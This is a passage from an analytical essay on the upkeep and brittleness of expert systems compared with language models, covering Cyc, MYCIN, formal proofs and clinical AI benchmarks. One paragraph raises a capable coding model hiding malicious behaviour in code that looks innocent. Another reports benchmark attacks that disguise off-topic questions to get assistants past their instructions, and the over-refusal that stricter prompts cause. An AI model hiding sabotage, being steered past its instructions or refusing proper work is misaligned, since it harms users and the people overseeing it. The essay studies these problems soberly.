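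In the studies closest to ripple-down rules, models learn from corrections. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about clinical trials. The researchers used an answer key to correct its answers to 299 questions, and a model turned the corrections into 24 small programs for calculating values. On 1,201 new questions, the share of correct values rose from 84.6 to 92.6 percent, cutting errors by about half. When the corrections covered only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1 to 90.5 percent, which shows that the programs had captured general rules. A busy clinician would be slower and less consistent than the answer key, and experts still have to approve each rule.

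Models can write exceptions too. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), one step identifies why a rule was too broad, and another rewrites it with more exceptions and examples. Compton's method would leave the old rule alone and attach the exception to it. Rewriting keeps the rule base shorter, but it can change answers that were right before, so it needs a wider set of tests.

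Another safeguard is to let the model propose rules but not choose which ones the system uses. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model to propose rules for a medical checklist, then selects among them by applying fixed statistical criteria to patient data set aside for the purpose. This protects against bad proposals where good data exist, but not against later changes in laboratory procedure, because the old data don't reflect them.

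Models might also help check the inputs, which caused many of the failures in hospitals. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) tested rules that models wrote to find errors in tables. Such a rule could flag a boiler's pressure jumping from 0.6 to 60. Between 87 and 100 percent of the rules ran without a problem. They scored 0.66 on average, where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms, but only 0.4 on entries that contradicted each other. The rules would catch some faults like the switch to kilopascals, but an owner could not rely on them to catch every one.

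Language models will probably make upkeep much cheaper, mainly by drafting and translating rules. But the tests of this were short, and a rule base can seem fine for its first few thousand changes, as XCON's did. It is too early to know what condition a rule base would be in after ten years of edits by models.

### Code that comes with a proof

Models can also prove that a program behaves as intended. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases that someone tries, a proof covers every case within its stated limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the firm Theorem in which the company's Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, though such proofs used to take experts years.

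The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, exact statements of what a program must do. While a test covers only the inputs someone tried, the matching specification requires the library not to crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

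Nobody has to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that proof writing suits language models because a small, separate program checks every step. If a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

This could solve some of the problems that made XCON hard to change. If Digital had written a specification requiring every drive in an order to end up in a cabinet, the proof would have failed when a maintainer's new rule left the RL02 drive unplaced, before any order reached the factory. A model could then repair the rule and write a new proof. Maintainers would not need to know how thousands of rules affect each other, as long as the specification covered everything they cared about.

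The specification is the weak point of a proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 ways of running the libraries, within a model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. They show that the code will not crash under those conditions, which is valuable for security, but not that it gives the right answer. Claude also proved a much stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of a compression method matches its published standard. This was possible because the standard already states exactly what the right output is.

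Expert systems seldom have such a standard. A proof could establish that the boiler program recommends a refill whenever the gauge reads below 1 bar. When the 0.5-bar boiler goes on sale, the recommendation will be wrong even though the proof is still valid. British Coal's clerks also couldn't have learned of a new court judgment from a proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that now that proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications and the assumptions behind them. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the part that still needs specialists, but the history of expert systems supports their claim.

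### Replacing neural networks with plain code

In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) propose a more ambitious use of the same abilities. They want language models to write AI systems as ordinary readable code, adding each feature or correction as a separate change that people and other programs can review. Developers would keep the powerful coding model locked inside a laboratory and release only the reviewed code. Segerie and Gédéon describe this as automating and generalizing the decades-old practice of building narrow expert systems.

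One example is Stockfish, a chess program that was already better than any human before it adopted neural networks in 2020. Its rating rose by more than 700 points while its code stayed about the same length. This is good evidence that a system can improve without becoming bloated, but the rules of chess don't change, so knowledge decay was never a problem for Stockfish.

Segerie and Gédéon's own prototype recognized one kind of flower in photographs. It combined small neural networks for parts such as petals and was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a conventional network and 50 percent for guessing. In a related experiment, Claude built a diagram of how visual features combine into objects, which grew with every image. Segerie and Gédéon worried that the diagram could become unmanageable and suggested having Claude reorganize it regularly. McDermott had similarly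 predicted that R1 would need more than one rewrite. Segerie and Gédéon call their proposal speculative, and coding models have improved greatly since 2024, so the prototype is weak evidence of what is possible now.

Reviewing the code may be the harder problem. A commenter on the proposal mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in code that looks innocent. A capable model might do the same in a system with millions of lines of code. Segerie and Gédéon want to confine the coding model because they admit they cannot guarantee its safety. They also assume, for now, that elaborate deception by the model is not a major concern. Strict limits on how the code is written would help, and if-then rules are easier to inspect than most code.

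All the model-based methods in these studies depend on general models, at least during upkeep. A hospital that wants a predictable bedside tool may accept this, because it can use the general model only for upkeep and have staff check the changes before they affect patients. The dependence is a more serious problem for people who hope narrow AI will make the most capable general models unnecessary, since the cheapest way to maintain narrow systems may be to keep a general model running.

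## Failures at the edge of the field

Even when upkeep has made every rule in an expert system correct, the system can still fail on a case that involves something no rule mentions, as the boiler program did when a customer smelled gas. The engine ignores any fact that isn't in any rule's conditions, however important it is.

### Missing common sense and missing expertise

In the classic example, an expert system concludes from laboratory results that a male patient is pregnant, because nobody has told it that only women become pregnant. Compton, Preston and colleagues (1996), in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, repeat the story but suspect that it may be apocryphal. The error is plausible, though, because if a pregnancy rule tests only laboratory values, the system will apply it to men too.

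*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes a failure in MYCIN, a medical expert system. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but included no concept of illness or death, so it could not work out that killing the bacteria was not enough.

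McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, still thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits. A doctor would presumably know that the diarrhea needed treatment too. When McCarthy asked experts whether MYCIN was ready to sell to doctors, some said yes, provided someone kept it current with new drugs and discoveries. Others said it was far from usable because it could not recognize its own limits. Upkeep and brittleness were separate problems, and solving one would not have solved the other.

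MYCIN did detect one kind of gap, a name missing from its vocabulary. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a user typed in a new bacterium, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response." It gave no warning about cholera because cholera was in its vocabulary.

In these examples, the missing knowledge is common sense, or close to it, and most users would notice the mistake. Compton and colleagues point out that expert systems also have gaps inside their own field, which only an expert would notice. Software can check whether a rule base covers every combination of facts, but this is seldom useful because there are too many combinations. The thyroid cases that Compton and colleagues used had 32 attributes, such as test results and the patient's sex. Even if each attribute had only two values, there would be more than 4 billion combinations, and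 the data set had 21,822 cases. Most combinations never occur. Experts' answers become rather speculative when the cases are unlike any they have seen, so a complete rule base would consist largely of guesses.

### A program that asks for help

Compton and colleagues did not try to cover every case. They wanted the program to recognize unfamiliar cases and ask an expert to check them. They used ripple-down rules because these send each case along a definite path through the rules and their exceptions. The method has four steps:

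1. For each path, the program stores every value it has seen for each attribute. For numbers, it stores only the lowest and highest.
2. When a new case follows that path, the program compares all the case's values with the stored ones, including values that no rule mentions.
3. If any value is new, the program gives its usual conclusion with a warning, and an expert checks it.
4. If the conclusion is right, the program adds the new value to its record. If it is wrong, the expert adds a rule, and the case's values start a new record for that rule.

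This method would probably catch the pregnant man. Every earlier patient on the path to "pregnant" was female, so "male" is a new value and triggers a warning, even though the program contains no facts about sex and pregnancy. It would also catch the smell of gas if the heating firm's call form had a box for it. It would miss the smell if the clerk typed it as a free-text note, because almost every note is different, and developers have to leave out any field that is unique to each case. Otherwise the program would warn about every case.

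The method can also help with some kinds of knowledge decay. The first call about the new 0.5-bar boiler would trigger a warning because the model's name is new. But if a medical society changed its advice about an ordinary patient, every value would be familiar, so the program would repeat the old advice without a warning.

In an earlier study, an expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand, with the warnings switched on. The program flagged every error it made. It also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases, mainly because the data included many tests from other branches of medicine. The expert said most of these warnings were easy to dismiss.

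Compton and colleagues ran a larger test, using a simulated expert as Kang and colleagues had. They started each knowledge base empty and corrected every error as it occurred. The table shows the totals for the whole development period.

| Data set | Cases | Attributes | Errors with no warning | Errors with no warning, as a share of all cases | Unnecessary warnings, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
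| Thyroid tests | 21,822 | 32 | 8% | 0.2% | about 15% |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 36 | 19% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 9 | 28% | 1.5% | 14% |

With the thyroid data, an expert would have had to check only 17 to 18 percent of the reports, and about one report in 500 would have contained an error that the program did not flag. This is a good result for a program that started with no rules, but it is a little optimistic because the simulation also corrected unflagged errors, which a laboratory that checked only flagged reports would never find. When Compton and colleagues corrected only the flagged errors, the share of missed errors rose from 8 to 14 percent, or about one report in 250.

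Most of the missed thyroid errors involved patients whose results were almost normal. Suppose one earlier patient had a slightly high level of TSH, another had a slightly low level of thyroid hormone, and "normal" was the right conclusion for both. A third patient has both abnormalities, which together may be an early sign of an underactive thyroid. Each value appeared in an earlier case, and the program checks only one attribute at a time, so it cannot detect the new combination and gives no warning.

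Tic-tac-toe shows the same weakness in an extreme form. Each attribute is one square of the board, and a cross in the corner means nothing without the other squares. Once every square has appeared on a path with a cross, with a nought and empty, that path can never trigger another warning.

The obvious remedy is to record combinations of attributes. The 32 thyroid attributes form 496 pairs, and Compton and colleagues thought pairs would probably be enough for laboratory reports, though tic-tac-toe would need groups of three. But recording pairs would produce more unnecessary warnings, so they suggested adding a second set of rules to withdraw warnings that an expert considers silly. For example, a record high TSH level triggers a warning about a diagnosis of underactive thyroid, although it makes the diagnosis more certain. They had not tested either idea.

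The method also seems unsuitable for most of the expert systems that companies used. When Compton and colleagues kept one record for each conclusion, instead of one for each path, the program missed 52 percent of the thyroid errors. Several paths can lead to the same conclusion, so a shared record can miss a value that is ordinary on one path but strange on another. Compton and colleagues expected the same problem in systems like XCON, where rules feed their results to other rules. Changes to the rules could also send old cases along new paths, which would make the stored records useless.

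### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

The Cyc project tried to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quote McCarthy's criticism of brittle programs and propose to spend the next decade building a large knowledge base about the everyday world. They argue that when people's expertise runs out, they fall back on more general knowledge and on analogies. For example, a doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. An expert system built on Cyc could fall back on general knowledge in the same way.

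*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper about Cyc, illustrates the need for common sense with a program that has many useful rules about skin diseases. The program has no information that inanimate objects don't get diseases, so it might well look for a rash on a rusty car.

To find facts this basic, Cyc's staff read ordinary texts and looked for what the writer had taken for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a horse that goes into a barn while "its head" is wet. Readers know the head belongs to the horse because barns don't have heads. A staff member would write this down, generalize it to "animals have heads," add related facts (two horses never share a head) and translate everything into formal logic. Software then flagged existing entries that seemed to contradict the new one. Often both were true in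 different contexts, so the staff member recorded the context for each.

By 1995 the Cyc project had taken about 100 person-years and had about a million hand-written assertions. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, lists some of them: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Lenat considered the million assertions a critical mass. From the mid-1990s, Cyc was supposed to learn more by processing language and by machine learning, with much less writing by hand.

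But people were still writing most of Cyc's knowledge base by hand decades later. Lenat and Marcus put the total at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, says the research cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Liu's *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, gives $200 million and 30 million rules.

These totals allow a rough check of one of the project's main predictions. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues expected additions to become easier as the knowledge base grew, because there would nearly always be a similar entry to copy. The staff wrote about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995. If Liu's figure of 30 million is right, they wrote about 15,000 per person-year after that, which is a real improvement but far from the takeoff Lenat had hoped for. The number of assertions is a crude measure,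 since Cyc's staff preferred one general rule to a million specific ones. Cycorp also tried larger teams, but total output generally fell because the work became less coherent.

Cyc also had trouble reasoning quickly with so much knowledge. Its general reasoning program could in principle draw any conclusion that followed from the assertions, but more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. Cycorp switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Although the project was meant to free programs from narrow expertise, by then more than 1,100 specialized modules, such as one for balancing chemical equations, did most of the reasoning. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff often asked human experts how they did it and wrote another module.

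Some evidence suggests that Cyc's common-sense knowledge was useful. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for detecting insider trading that used an old organizational chart to find a possible case. Two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc contained the fact that people who sit together know each other. Cycorp still had to interview experts and study documents for each new customer, as any knowledge engineer would.

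Few people outside the company adopted Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception lukewarm and suggests that the system's being closed may be the reason. Liu also blames secrecy, and concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc. General intelligence is a harsher standard than Cyc's original aim of curing brittleness, but Cycorp doesn't seem to have published a test of that aim either. Such a test would compare an expert system's mistakes with and without Cyc underneath it.

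A narrow system needs some knowledge of what lies outside its field to recognize the field's limits well. Cyc's history suggests that this knowledge is hard to supply. Lenat described Cyc as an expert system whose field is "all everyday objects and actions," and no hospital could afford to build such a system for itself.

### Language models and questions they should not answer

Language models learned much of this everyday knowledge from text. Lenat had dismissed this kind of automatic learning in 1995 as a "free-lunch" tactic. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus could still show that ChatGPT said Romeo kills himself at the end of the play but then could not say whether he dies during it. Such mistakes are now rare. A current model would very probably question a pregnancy result for a man or tell a customer who smells gas to leave the house.

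The second part of McCarthy's definition of brittleness was that programs usually don't recognize their own limitations. This is still a problem for language models. AbstentionBench, a set of tests published in 2025, measures whether a model declines to answer when it should. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 of its questions, of which 45 percent are unanswerable. An unanswerable question may leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, have several possible meanings, be a matter of opinion, have no known answer, or have an answer that has changed since the model's training. The other 55 percent are answerable, so a model that refuses everything also scores badly.

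According to *PhantomBench* (2026), research with AbstentionBench found that models of all sizes and from all the main developers often answer when they should abstain, and that training in step-by-step reasoning makes this worse. *PhantomBench* tests models on concepts that do not exist and finds that their behavior on these predicts their behavior on rare real ones well. A medical assistant that confidently describes an invented disease is therefore likely to be unreliable about rare diseases. MYCIN was safer in this one respect because it rejected any name not in its vocabulary.

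A curated assistant should also refuse questions that have good answers but belong to another field. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models standing instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. The instructions listed what the assistant should and should not do, with examples of refusals. Each assistant then received 50 questions it should answer, 3,351 factual questions from unrelated subjects, and disguised versions of the unrelated questions, which another model had reworded to look as if they belonged to the assistant's field. The table gives the error rates in English for the models available only through their developers.

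| Model | Proper questions refused | Off-topic questions answered | Disguised off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 1.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |

Models that anyone can download mostly did worse. The small Llama-3.1 (8B) answered 75 percent of the plain off-topic questions and 98 percent of the disguised ones. Mistral (24B) answered almost none of the plain ones and 24 percent of the disguised ones, but it also refused 27 percent of the on-topic questions. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. The Qwen-3 models refused on average 74 percent of plain off-topic questions without it and 50 percent with it, although one model improved greatly.

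One mistake can also lead to others in the same conversation. Lei and colleagues set up a personnel assistant on Llama-3.3 (70B) that refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions. After answering a single disguised one, it refused only 53 percent.

All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. The test is also an imperfect measure of brittleness, because a bank's assistant that correctly answers a chemistry question has broken its instructions but harmed nobody. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that misses such obvious cases can't be trusted with subtler rules, which is reasonable but goes beyond what they measured. The more dangerous cases are probably closer to the assistant's field, such as when someone asks about a child and the assistant's guidelines cover only adults.

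### What a stricter assistant costs

Lei and colleagues tried to make the assistants stricter by adding a sentence after each question. One version told the model to rewrite the question in its simplest form before responding, which tends to remove the disguise. Another told it to disregard the text above and focus on its standing instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the first version cut the share of disguised questions answered from 63 to 29 percent but raised the share of proper questions refused from 3 to 18 percent. The second cut the share of disguised questions answered to 6 percent but raised the share of proper questions refused to 43 percent.

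Imagine a hospital assistant that receives 1,000 questions a day. Of these, 950 are proper, and 50 look proper but really fall outside its guidelines. If its error rates matched those for proper and disguised questions in the test, a typical day would look like this:

| Setup | Proper questions refused | Outside questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 32 | 31 |
| With rewriting | 172 | 15 |
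| With the reminder | 413 | 3 |

Rewriting prevents about 17 wrong answers but adds 140 refusals, or about 8 for each wrong answer prevented. Switching from rewriting to the reminder adds about 21 refusals for each further wrong answer prevented. The hospital should therefore add rewriting only if a wrong answer does at least 8 times as much harm as a needless refusal, and switch to the reminder only if a wrong answer does at least 21 times as much. If outside questions were twice as common, these thresholds would fall to about 4 and 10.

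A wrong dose could easily be 21 times as harmful as sending a nurse to look something up. But if the assistant refuses four in ten proper questions, nurses may stop using it, as the users of many early expert systems did. The combined score that Lei and colleagues use can't resolve this tradeoff, because it gives equal weight to accepting proper questions and refusing off-topic ones, however rare off-topic questions are. Rewriting gets the better combined score for Flash-Lite, but it would be the wrong choice for a hospital where wrong answers are only five times as harmful as refusals.

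A better model can reduce both kinds of error. On the same 1,000 questions, Claude Opus 4.1 would wrongly refuse about two and wrongly answer about two. Switching to it would help the hospital much more than adding either sentence to Flash-Lite, but the narrow assistant would then run on one of the most capable general models of the time.

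## How curated tools compare with general models

A hospital that pays people to keep a tool's content correct will want to know whether the tool gives better answers than a general model that needs no such upkeep. The best comparisons come from medicine, where curated tools range from DXplain, the hand-built diagnosis program that Massachusetts General Hospital has maintained since the 1980s, to OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical literature.

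### DXplain against two chatbots

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) tested DXplain, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. Three academic medical centers had compiled the cases more than 20 years earlier, and definitive tests, follow-up or autopsies had established the diagnoses. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the chatbots were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

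The chatbots read each case as ordinary text. DXplain accepts only terms from its vocabulary of about 6,100 findings, so six physicians first marked the findings in the cases. Feldman and Hoffer, DXplain's medical editors, then translated those findings into its terms without knowing the diagnoses. Each system produced a ranked list of 25 possible diagnoses.

| System | Right diagnosis on the list, with laboratory results | Right diagnosis in the top five, with laboratory results | Right diagnosis on the list, without laboratory results |
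|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% | 39% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 64% | 36% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 39% |

DXplain came first, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With laboratory results, it beat ChatGPT by only three cases. The table also gives DXplain's best results, which came from entering every finding. Doctors currently enter only the findings they consider relevant, and when the researchers did the same, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 64 percent of cases, the same as ChatGPT. Much stronger models have since replaced both chatbots, which were the versions available in March 2024, so the trial can't show how DXplain would do against a general model today.

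DXplain left the right disease off its list in nine cases, even though its knowledge base included all 36 diseases. In one case, the profile of cryoglobulinemia, a disease of abnormal blood proteins, lacked a laboratory finding that the patient had. In another, the patient had a tear in the wall of the aorta and three weeks of chest pain, and the knowledge base counted the long duration too heavily against that diagnosis. An editor can correct both entries in a few minutes.

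The systems also missed different cases. DXplain listed the right diagnosis for 27 of the 36 cases under at least one way of entering them, and at least one of the chatbots did so for six of the other nine. Together they covered 33, although a doctor would have had to read three long lists to benefit. Feldman and colleagues suggest a more practical combination, in which a language model picks out the findings from a patient's record and enters them into DXplain. They also suggest asking language models to justify diagnoses that DXplain missed, which could reveal gaps in DXplain's knowledge base.

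### OpenEvidence and its rivals

OpenEvidence is a different kind of curated tool because a language model writes its answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) classes it among the clinical tools that rely on retrieval. The language model's contribution is hard to judge because the underlying models and training methods of such products are not public, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

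A comparison of OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 is therefore between two language models, one of which comes with selected sources and instructions written for doctors. If OpenEvidence did better, that would be good evidence that selecting sources and tailoring the product help, but it would not show that a hospital could manage without the kind of technology that general models use.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search switched on. The study used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. One doctor asked how soon after a birth to repeat a blood sugar test in a patient with prediabetes, and another asked what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. For each question, a physician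 from the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. The study involved 149 physicians.

The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. For example, if physicians preferred a system in 45 of 100 comparisons, preferred a rival in 20 and called the answers about equal in 35, the system's win difference would be 45 − 20, or +25 points. A system that always won would score +100, and one that won as often as it lost would score zero.

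OpenEvidence had the highest win difference on accuracy, at +24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also came first on clinical usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources, with its largest lead (+38.8) on sources.

A win difference doesn't measure error rates, because one answer can win when both are right or both are wrong. Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 in only 38 percent of direct comparisons, and the rest were ties or losses. When Feng and colleagues counted only the answers physicians called "much better," OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to +9.6. OpenEvidence seems to have been slightly better fairly often, which is useful to a doctor but a smaller advantage than the headline figure may suggest.

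### OpenEvidence's part in the study

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. According to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, the company also started the project, approaching the researchers three days after a rival study found its product worse than general models.

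The researchers took reasonable precautions. None is affiliated with the company, they fixed the statistical plan in advance, and Feng analyzed the ratings without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone who doubts the result can have other physicians grade the same answers.

These precautions don't rule out all bias. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2 percent completed the evaluation. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognized its style or grown used to it. Its lead on accuracy was 33.8 among account holders and 22.6 among the others. Both figures include some ratings made with citations visible, which helped OpenEvidence. Familiarity may explain part of the lead, but probably not most of it.

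The choice of questions may matter more, since doctors may bring OpenEvidence the questions it answers well. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 187 questions from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations from OpenAI. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, by 14.1 points. This result is probably a better guide than the earlier 24.7-point lead to how the tool would do on questions from elsewhere.

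Physicians also tended to prefer the longer answer. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter one in 83 percent of its comparisons, which may help explain why it came last. OpenEvidence led by 17.2 even when its answer was the shorter one.

### The study that found the opposite

The rival study was *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, which Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The team, mostly from NYU Langone Health, compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (the chatbot of a long-established medical reference work), with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget gives the scores on two public tests of 500 questions each.

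| System | Medical exam questions answered correctly | HealthBench score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The team also used 100 questions that NYU's physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the general models again scored higher than the two clinical tools. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries above Google's search results.

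Critics objected mainly to the two public tests, because the answers are online and a general model may have learned them in training. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the journal's reviewers raised this problem and that the team added the 100 private questions in response. Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati then published a reply in the same journal, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*. As the title indicates, they thought the tests were too limited to support such a broad conclusion.

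OpenEvidence went further and demanded a retraction. It alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because NYU had asked to use OpenEvidence's technology in an in-house medical AI and the company had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, stood by the study and its disclosures. Both sides have some stake in the outcome, so the study designs deserve more attention than the accusations.

### How both results could be right

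OpenEvidence trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points on HealthBench in the NYU study but beat all its rivals on it in the study by Feng and colleagues. Because both teams used the same benchmark, the choice of questions can't fully explain the opposite results.

Three AI models graded the HealthBench answers at NYU, while physicians compared the answers in the later study. Feng and colleagues also had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons on the OpenEvidence questions, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. The AI graders at NYU could have favored general models in the same way. But the models in the later study mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so this bias may not account for a gap as large as 25 points.

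The way researchers accessed the tools may also have affected the results. The NYU team had to type every question into the clinical tools by hand, because the companies did not offer an automated connection. Feng and colleagues used an automated connection. When Wu and colleagues tested clinical products both ways on another set of questions, the results were worse by hand in every case, but they ran the two kinds of test up to two months apart, so the products may have changed in between.

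The origin of the 100 private questions might explain the result on them. Grading by AI can't explain it, because clinicians graded the answers, and neither can answer keys in the training data, because the questions were private. NYU's questions came from doctors who were using a general model, and the later study's came from doctors who were using OpenEvidence, so each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician, told Spichak that he divides his questions in this way, looking up drug doses in OpenEvidence but taking tricky cases to a general model. If that is common, both studies could be right about the questions they used.

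Oermann suggested to Palmer that the length of questions mattered, since NYU's doctors asked short ones and OpenEvidence's users asked much longer ones. This seems less convincing, because Feng and colleagues printed a random sample of 20 of their questions, and none is longer than a sentence.

The rating methods also differed. NYU's clinicians scored each answer separately on a four-point scale, apparently without regard to specialty. A cardiologist who sees two answers about a heart drug side by side is more likely to notice that one leaves out a warning. But a direct comparison can also turn a trivial difference into a win.

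### Questions from neither side

Wu and colleagues used a more neutral source of questions. They started with 100 requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered them lightly to protect patients, and added 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it could seriously harm the patient.

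In the July 2026 version, four clinical tools (from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health) made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 percent for the general models. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37 percent of cases.

More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. So the clinical tools may have done better partly because their developers had already instructed them to be thorough. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding a prompt that encouraged complete answers. The general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, but the clinical tools still did better. Better instructions seem to explain only part of their advantage.

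This is probably the strongest evidence in favor of curated tools, but the researchers showed the companies their results from manual tests before the companies decided whether to allow automated testing. A company with poor results therefore had a reason to decline. UpToDate did not take part, which may have made the clinical tools look better as a group.

A Chinese test gave more mixed results. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared eight general models with OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model. Baichuan-M4 came first and OpenEvidence second, but OpenEvidence's score of 0.449 was practically the same as the 0.446 of Kimi-K3, a general model. OpenEvidence ranked first at interpreting laboratory reports but seventh on short written cases. Most of the guidelines used for scoring were Chinese,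 which may have put OpenEvidence at a disadvantage.

All ten systems answered at least 97 percent of the questions about guidelines correctly, so a curated tool can no longer gain much advantage from knowing what a well-known guideline recommends, at least until the guideline changes. The systems differed more in how well they applied the recommendations to a patient.

On balance, curated sources and careful design seem able to make a language model at least as useful to doctors as the best general models of the same period, and probably less likely to leave something out. None of these studies ran the same model with and without the curated sources, so they don't show how much the sources contributed. They also evaluated the models' answers, not the effects on patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves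 patients' health.

### Models with extra medical training

Developers can also specialize a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on material from one field. The results have depended heavily on what researchers compared the fine-tuned model with.

Early in 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models? (2023)* reported that fairly small models trained on hospital notes did substantially better than much larger general models given only instructions and examples. But in November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning? (2023)* reported that GPT-4, with better prompts and no specialized medical training, beat Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2 by a large margin on medical exam questions.

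*Large Language Models in the Clinic (2024)* comes closer than either result to showing what fine-tuning does to a particular model. It compares medical models with general LLaMA-2 models of the same size, and the medical models did better on every reasoning test. But a newer general model with much greater abilities can still outperform a fine-tuned one.

Later benchmarks fit this pattern. In HIVMedQA, a 2025 set of questions about HIV care, medically tuned models did not always beat general ones. In BRIDGE, which uses text from real clinical practice in nine languages, tuned models built on older general models often did worse than newer general models. In Medmarks, a large collection of open medical tests, tuned models beat their general counterparts, but the leading general models scored highest overall.

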